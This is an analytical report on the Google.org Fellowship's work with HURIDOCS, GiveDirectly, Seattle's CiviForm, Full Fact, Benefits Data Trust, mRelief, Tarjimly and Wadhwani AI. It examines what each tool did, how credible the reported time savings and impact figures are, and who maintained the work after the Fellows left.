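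The database runs on Uwazi, HURIDOCS's open-source software for document collections. Other groups that used Uwazi had similar trouble. During the Fellowship, Finch (2019) reported in *A collaborative effort to make the machine work for human rights information* that some spent up to 16 hours processing a single document. HURIDOCS had a $1 million Google.org grant, and its Fellows worked there from October 2019 to March 2020. Their skills ranged from machine learning and software development to user research and product management, according to *Google Fellowship* (2020), a former staff member's blog post.

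In November 2019, the Fellows and HURIDOCS met UPR Info, the children's charity Plan International and other partners in Madrid to find out which parts of the work took longest. The partners raised some problems that had nothing to do with machine learning, such as needing to keep working when the internet failed and finding parts of Uwazi hard to navigate. Finch took this as a warning against treating AI as the answer to everything. But the Fellows' main project was a classifier, with UPR Info and Plan International as pilot users.

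HURIDOCS's *By using machine learning, human rights organisations can better curate large information collections* explains how the classifier works. After comparing several models, the team chose BERT and trained it on more than 60,000 examples that UPR Info had labelled by hand, at least 12 times as many as Full Fact's staff had labelled for its own model. UPR Info's years of tedious sorting had produced the training data for a tool that would speed up the rest. The classifier can give a text more than one topic. For example, a recommendation to keep pregnant girls in school might belong under both education and women's rights.

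UPR Info's staff must accept or reject each suggestion, and the model learns from their decisions. This keeps a person responsible for the database, where a wrong topic could hide a recommendation from people looking for it. HURIDOCS should also be able to measure the model's accuracy easily by counting how often staff reject a suggestion, but it does not appear to have published that figure or any other measure of accuracy.

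HURIDOCS has instead published the time saved. UPR Info used to need two to three months to update its database after each round of reviews, and now needs one week. *Unlocking human rights information with machine learning* (Danciu, 2021) describes the work as 13 times faster. That is right if the update used to take three months, or 13 weeks. If it took two months, the work is about nine times faster. In its current materials, HURIDOCS gives a more cautious figure of "up to 10 times" for Uwazi's machine learning tools in general.

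A large saving is plausible, since checking a suggested topic is quicker than choosing one from a long list. But HURIDOCS's *Using machine learning in Uwazi to support human rights documentation work* (2025) attributes the estimate to Grace Kwak Danciu, one of the Fellows who built the tool, and not to anyone at UPR Info. Danciu had since joined HURIDOCS's board and become its chair. No comparable figure seems to exist for Plan International, although HURIDOCS described both pilots as successful.

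Uwazi's machine learning now does much more than the Fellows' classifier. Google.org gave HURIDOCS another grant in 2023. HURIDOCS's *Machine learning for accessible human rights information* (2025) lists tools that extract names and dates, detect the layout of PDFs, create tables of contents and translate text. Topic suggestions help CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights, where a researcher could spend 30 minutes to three hours entering one document. SOS-Defenders, which documents arbitrary detentions of human rights defenders, used the translation tool to translate 800 records into five languages. HURIDOCS's *Uwazi and machine learning* reports that the tool now supports more than 20 languages.

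### Seven newcomers in a staff of twenty

HURIDOCS also published the fullest account of what hosting Fellows is like, in interviews with three of its staff and three of the Fellows. The interviews probably leave out the worst moments, because HURIDOCS was a grateful grantee and published them on its own website as the Fellowship ended. The complaints they do include are therefore more informative than the praise.

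HURIDOCS had about 20 employees, so the Fellows increased the number of people working there by roughly a third at once. Tomàs Andreu, its chief technology officer, said in HURIDOCS's *Cross-sector collaborations “are essential to creating sustainable and robust solutions”* that organisations normally absorb newcomers one at a time. The team had only six months, so it had to skip some of the usual introduction, and it "felt like a clash of cultures" in which both sides had to adapt.

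Natalie Widmann, the machine learning specialist, had worked on the idea at HURIDOCS since 2016. She said the Fellows made decisions and wrote software very fast, "sometimes too fast for me". She wanted longer discussions so that users' needs, rather than earlier technical choices, would guide the work. Moving this fast is a risk with a temporary team, because the permanent staff have to live with choices they had little time to question.

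The Fellows had a different complaint about speed. In HURIDOCS's *A small group of dedicated people are not to be underestimated*, the engineer Benjamin Dittes said the team took almost a month of the six-month Fellowship to agree on an initial design, which kept changing as they learned what the existing code and the models could do. Samantha Schaevitz, another engineer, spent much of the first half getting to know people and learning new technologies. Widmann and Dittes may both be right, since a team that starts slowly has more reason to hurry later.

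Dittes had never worked in a mostly remote team, and Danciu had to get used to an organisation that communicated by chat rather than email. Danciu also spent a lot of time explaining machine learning to partners, some of whom expected either magic or disaster. Mila Guilhem, HURIDOCS's project manager, avoided the term "training data" and told partners that the algorithm would learn from part of their data.

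HURIDOCS staff kept some of the Fellows' habits. Andreu said the staff would communicate better and document more of their work. Widmann began recording her experiments and ideas so that colleagues could use them, and she started asking for feedback, which had previously made her anxious. Guilhem learned user research methods that she could apply to other projects. Dittes was proud of what the team had built but discovered that he did not enjoy building web applications.

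## What happens to the work after the Fellows leave?

Once the Fellows return to Google, somebody else has to own, maintain and pay for the tool. The results have varied widely among partners. Seattle paid four people to run its benefits portal, and other governments have since adopted it. GiveDirectly was still using its disaster map in 2024, with help from a Google team. Full Fact lost Google's funding in 2025 but owns its software and still develops it. Benefits Data Trust, an American nonprofit, closed less than five months after Google.org named it as a partner, and there seems to be no public record of what the Fellows built there.

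### GiveDirectly's map of damage and poverty

GiveDirectly wanted a better way to choose where to send cash after a disaster. When Hurricane Harvey hit Texas in 2017, GiveDirectly chose Houston based on media coverage and word of mouth. It largely overlooked Port Arthur, a smaller city that was among the worst hit, according to Freethink's *Getting disaster relief to the people who need it most*. Four Fellows then spent six months building Delphi, an online map that scores small census areas by storm damage and poverty.

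Users decide how much weight to give each factor and can set minimum levels. A Fast Company article that Bencana Kesehatan reposted gives two possible minimums: 30 percent of residents on food stamps, or 50 percent of the area damaged. Here is how these settings would affect two invented areas, assuming that the score is a simple weighted average:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents on food stamps | 60% | 20% |
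| Property damaged | 40% | 90% |
| Score with equal weights | 50 | 55 |
| Score with 70% weight on poverty | 54 | 41 |
| Meets the 30% poverty minimum? | Yes | No |
| Meets the 50% damage minimum? | No | Yes |

With equal weights, B comes first because the damage there is so severe. If GiveDirectly gives poverty more weight, A comes first. Applying both minimums would exclude both areas, even though each has a serious problem. GiveDirectly therefore still has to decide what counts as need, and Delphi lets it apply that decision quickly across a whole region.

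In 2022, GiveDirectly used Delphi after hurricanes in Puerto Rico and Florida and sent $3.3 million to 4,748 households within weeks. In 2017, it took seven months to find and pay 6,363 recipients. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped 6x our disaster response speed* (2023) calls this six times faster, which implies that the 2022 work took about five weeks. Since GiveDirectly paid fewer recipients in 2022, it paid only about 4.5 times as many per month as in 2017.

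Delphi was one of three tools behind this gain. The damage estimates came from SKAI, an AI model that Google developed with the UN World Food Programme. People labelled about 500 buildings in aerial photographs as damaged or undamaged, and SKAI estimated the damage to hundreds of thousands of others. With SKAI and Delphi, GiveDirectly chose its target areas in a few hours instead of spending weeks inspecting homes block by block.

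The third tool was an app from Propel, a company that helps people manage their food stamps. GiveDirectly had previously enrolled people at in-person events, which took about 25 minutes per person, and loaded money onto their debit cards one to two weeks later. Propel's users enrolled in about three minutes, and over 90 percent had the money within a day. Propel probably accounts for most of the time saved, since enrolling thousands of people in person is slow even in well-chosen places. Delphi's main benefit is probably pointing GiveDirectly to places like Port Arthur. GiveDirectly's figures measure speed, so they don't show how well Delphi does this.

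The app also determined who could get help. Propel served only 5 million of the 22 million households on food stamps (Angueira, 2024, *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene*). Undocumented immigrants cannot get food stamps, and other poor people never apply for them or have no smartphone. In a test in Puerto Rico, fewer than 200 of the 700 people GiveDirectly notified accepted its offer (*Using Algorithms to Deliver Disaster Aid*, Communications of the ACM). GiveDirectly thought many had suspected a scam. It describes the remote method as a supplement to other aid and has considered adding web applications and in-person enrolment.

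GiveDirectly used the same three tools after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in October 2024. It invited people on a Tuesday and planned to pay nearly 1,000 households $1,000 each that Friday. But it had raised only $1.2 million, so money limited the response more than speed did. By then, FEMA, the US government's emergency agency, had paid $522 million to more than 693,000 households.

A Google team still ran SKAI for GiveDirectly in 2024, so the charity depended on Google for the damage estimates. It is unclear who maintains Delphi. Google.org hoped other relief organisations would use it too. The American Red Cross expressed interest early on, but a later list of its assessment tools and data sources in Communications of the ACM did not include Delphi.

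### CiviForm: ordinary software with a paid maintainer

CiviForm has spread further. Seattle residents use the website to apply for city benefits, such as childcare subsidies and cheaper transit, and can reuse their details across applications. It doesn't use AI, although the city may later try AI for filling in forms and checking documents.

Seattle had worked on the problem for three years before 13 Fellows arrived in January 2021. The mayor had ordered work on a single portal in 2017, city staff had consulted residents, and engineers from the travel company Expedia had built a benefits calculator. The Fellows could start from a well-understood problem, so the first version launched that June.

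Georgetown University students wrote a case study of the City of Seattle's *CiviForm*, based on interviews with more than ten people involved. After the Fellows left, the city funded four full-time staff through 2024: a product manager, two developers and a business systems analyst. Although the software is free, the students considered all four necessary to manage and improve the portal. Some interviewees had worried about a "big tech firm telling the City what to do", but they found the collaboration friendly, and the partners agreed that the city should own CiviForm's development.

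City staff also reconciled definitions across Seattle's benefit programs, which engineers could not do for them. According to Data-Smart's *How Seattle Built a Benefits Portal to Share Benefits Widely*, staff found nine definitions of "household size" and identified two that all the programs could use. Otherwise, residents would have had to answer slightly different versions of the same question.

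Other governments needed someone to maintain the shared code, and Google.org chose Exygy, a company that builds and maintains public-sector software. Exygy also plans new features, and a small city doesn't need to maintain its own version. Each government keeps its own data and does not share it with Exygy or Google.org. Governments can join for free, but Exygy charges for custom features and for help with launching the portal, which gives it a commercial reason to keep CiviForm working. It is unclear whether the fees cover Exygy's costs or how much Google.org contributes.

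By late 2025, Bloomington in Indiana, Charlotte in North Carolina and the state of Arkansas had adopted CiviForm. Fellows also helped with the Arkansas launch, so Google's free work extended beyond Seattle. The City of Seattle's *Seattle's One-Stop-Shop Benefits Portal Named One of Time Magazine's Best Inventions* (2025) quotes the city's technology director as saying that CiviForm "helps over eight million people beyond Seattle". Those three places have about four million residents in total, so this cannot be a count of their users.

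Seattle's own figures are more useful. The portal had received over 50,000 applications by autumn 2025, including more than 19,000 that year. An application took seven minutes on average, down 77 percent from 30 minutes before the portal. Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* gives a 90 percent cut and appears to attribute it to residents of North Carolina and Arkansas. The Georgetown students had reported an average of three minutes during Seattle's pilot, which is 90 percent less than 30, so Google.org may have applied an early Seattle result to those states.

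Seattle also wanted people to claim benefits they had not known about, but there is less evidence that CiviForm has achieved this. In its first 14 months, it had 10,068 applicants and connected about 2,000 residents to at least two programs. That is promising, but the city has mainly publicised the number of applications, which includes those from people who were turned down or are still waiting. In 2025, for example, over 4,000 people used the portal to join a waiting list for help with buying fruit and vegetables.

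### Full Fact after Google's money

Full Fact has kept its claim-finding software running without Google, though with a smaller staff. Google kept funding the charity until 2025, long after the Fellows left. In 2024, Full Fact received more than £1 million, over a third of its income, from Google or funds that Google supports. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that the largest grant was £443,482 for the AI tools. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had cut or not renewed all of this support.

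The charity said it thought Google and other large technology companies were influenced by a "perceived need to please the current US administration", which was hostile to fact-checking. Google does not appear to have explained the funding decision publicly. It did explain a related decision in 2025 to stop displaying fact checks in a special format in its search results, saying this would "help streamline the results page" (Poynter, 2025).

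Full Fact's explanation is plausible. Google ended several kinds of support around the same time, and Meta had ended its American fact-checking program earlier that year. But this evidence is circumstantial, and Google may have changed its priorities. Full Fact was more certain in its late-2026 appeal on Big Give's *Fighting misinformation* (2026), where it said that big tech companies had cut its funding "to avoid becoming targets themselves".

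Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce, at the end of 2025. Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt that it was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier. But it kept its technology team, and it could continue to develop the tools because it owns the intellectual property in them.

Paying for that development is harder. Full Fact's *Funding* lists income of £3.05 million for 2025, slightly more than the year before. About £360,000 of this still came from Google, so the full loss will appear only in the 2026 accounts. Full Fact sells access to its software, but it listed sales of about £11,000 in 2023 and £93,000 in 2024, far less than Google's grant for the tools. It has also won £400,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder of AI projects. That money is for the first year of a new project to measure the accuracy of chatbots,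 so it does not directly replace the lost funding for fact-checking tools.

### Benefits Data Trust closes

Benefits Data Trust had far more serious money problems. The Philadelphia nonprofit helped people apply for food stamps, health coverage and other benefits, mostly by phone. At the end of March 2024, Google.org announced that Fellows would help it build an AI assistant for caseworkers. The board voted in June to close, and on 24 August the organisation shut its call center and laid off all 273 employees. Even if the Fellows had started the day of the announcement, they could not have completed six months of work before it closed.

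Benefits Data Trust was a strong candidate by the technical standards that Google.org used to choose partners. It had its own engineers and already used AI, including in a digital adviser for students applying for college aid, as its then chief executive, Trooper Sanders, wrote in *BDT Launches AI and Human Services Learning Hub*. But its income was a weakness, because government contracts had never covered the full cost of the service, as its founder, Warren Kantor, explained in the organization's closing statement (2024). Donations filled the gap, but the higher level they reached during the pandemic did not last.

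Google.org would have found the collapse hard to predict. In December 2023, the nonprofit's leaders told the board that they expected to break even in 2024 on revenue of $32 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust is leaving employees and supporters in the dark* (2024). The organisation also had $12 million in unrestricted reserves. But there was some warning, because it had just cut 43 positions, most of them vacant. Keeping a project running after the Fellows leave depends as much on the partner's ability to pay its engineers as on having engineers.

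In WHYY's *Philly's Benefits Data Trust shutters after 20 years*, former manager Mike Pearson gave another possible reason for the failure. He said the organisation had spent a lot of engineering time and money on chatbots and eligibility screeners that had limited use. He was criticising self-service products, whereas the Fellows' tool was for caseworkers, but a new AI tool would still have given a shrinking staff more to maintain.

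It is not publicly known how much of the assistant the Fellows finished or whether anyone kept it. Route Fifty's *A nonprofit's abrupt closure puts access to public benefits at risk* (2024) reported that around 120 employees asked in an open letter what would happen to the chatbots and screening applications. Kantor mentioned "preserving technology and other assets" in a statement but did not name a recipient.

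The idea continued elsewhere. Nava, a company that builds government services, had been exploring AI for caseworkers with Benefits Data Trust, using $3 million from the Gates Foundation and Google.org (Nava, 2024). In June 2025, Nava announced another $1.5 million from Google.org for AI agents that complete benefit applications under a caseworker's supervision (Nava, 2025). There is no sign that Nava used the Fellows' code, though it may well have used what it learned from the earlier collaboration. An outside maintainer like Exygy might have kept the code available to others.

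### mRelief and Tarjimly

The two other nonprofits that received Fellows through the first Generative AI Accelerator have fared better. mRelief, which helps people apply for food stamps, planned an AI assistant to guide them through the process. Its technology chief, Dize Hacioglu, said in GitLab Foundation's *In Conversation with mRelief* that mRelief was improving its existing chatbot for this purpose and had received help from Google. mRelief also planned to build its own model for checking applicants' documents, but this proved unworkable. Tribe AI, a firm that mRelief hired with a different grant, suggested using an existing tool instead.

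Writers Project Ghana's *Rose Afriyie*, a biography of mRelief's co-founder, suggests that both features are now in use. mRelief was still operating in January 2026, when OpenAI's *Turning benefits eligibility into groceries with AI* (2026) described how mRelief's founders also used ChatGPT. It is unclear how much of the chatbot the Fellows wrote or whether it helps more people get food stamps. A good measure of whether it helps is the share of applications that succeed. Before mRelief introduced the document checker, 70 percent of applications made through its service succeeded, compared with 58 percent of others. A higher rate among people who used the chatbot would be encouraging, although they might differ from other applicants.

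Tarjimly, which connects refugees with volunteer translators, used a $1.3 million Google.org grant for a tool called First Pass. The tool produces an instant translation that a volunteer then corrects, according to WHEC's *A volunteer network of interpreters wants to make refugees' languages more accessible*. Tarjimly had planned a very similar tool when it was due to host Fellows, so they probably worked on First Pass. Fast Forward's *Atif Javed uses AI to ensure no one gets lost in translation* also lists AI translation among the service's features. Tarjimly helped over 600,000 refugees in 2024, according to the news profile *Tarjimly* (2025), but that total does not show how many benefited from First Pass. Google also stood to gain, since Tarjimly planned to open its data on less common languages to partners including Google.

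### Assessments of the whole program

Few assessments look beyond a single project. Nonprofit Quarterly's conditional approval dates from 2019, before most of these tools existed, so it was based on the idea rather than on results. In Google.org's own *Impact Report 2025*, partners reported that the Fellowship cut the time they needed to reach their goals on supported projects by an average of more than 60 percent.

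This is weak evidence. Google.org does not say how many partners answered or how they estimated the time they would otherwise have needed. A nonprofit without engineers might never have built the tool, in which case there is no sensible time to compare with. Partners who want more funding from Google.org also have a reason to overstate the saving. Google.org reports a larger saving, over two-thirds, from the use of AI among organisations it supports in general. The two figures measure different things, but they are no evidence that adding a team of Fellows saves more time than a grant for AI work alone.

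*Impact Report 2025* is more specific about CottonAce, an app that advises Indian cotton farmers on when to spray against pests. Nine Fellows spent six months helping the Indian nonprofit Wadhwani AI develop it, and a $2 million grant supported the work. Farmers photograph the pests they catch, and the app counts them and recommends what to do. Google.org reports that farmers' profits have risen 20 percent and pesticide use has fallen 25 percent since the app's release.

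It does not explain how anyone measured these changes or whether there was a comparison group. Weather and cotton prices also affect profits, and the farmer Google.org presents as an example used pheromone traps along with the app. India's government has built CottonAce's models into its national pest surveillance system, which is a stronger sign of success. A government is also better able than most charities to keep paying for the software.

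The Georgetown students' case study of CiviForm is closer to an independent assessment, because they worked for neither Google nor the city. But they wrote it for the city, relied on people involved in the project and finished about a year after the launch. They could not test whether Seattle would have done as well by spending the same money on a software company. A better evaluation would compare organisations that hosted Fellows with similar finalists that received only a grant, and check several years later which tools people still used.
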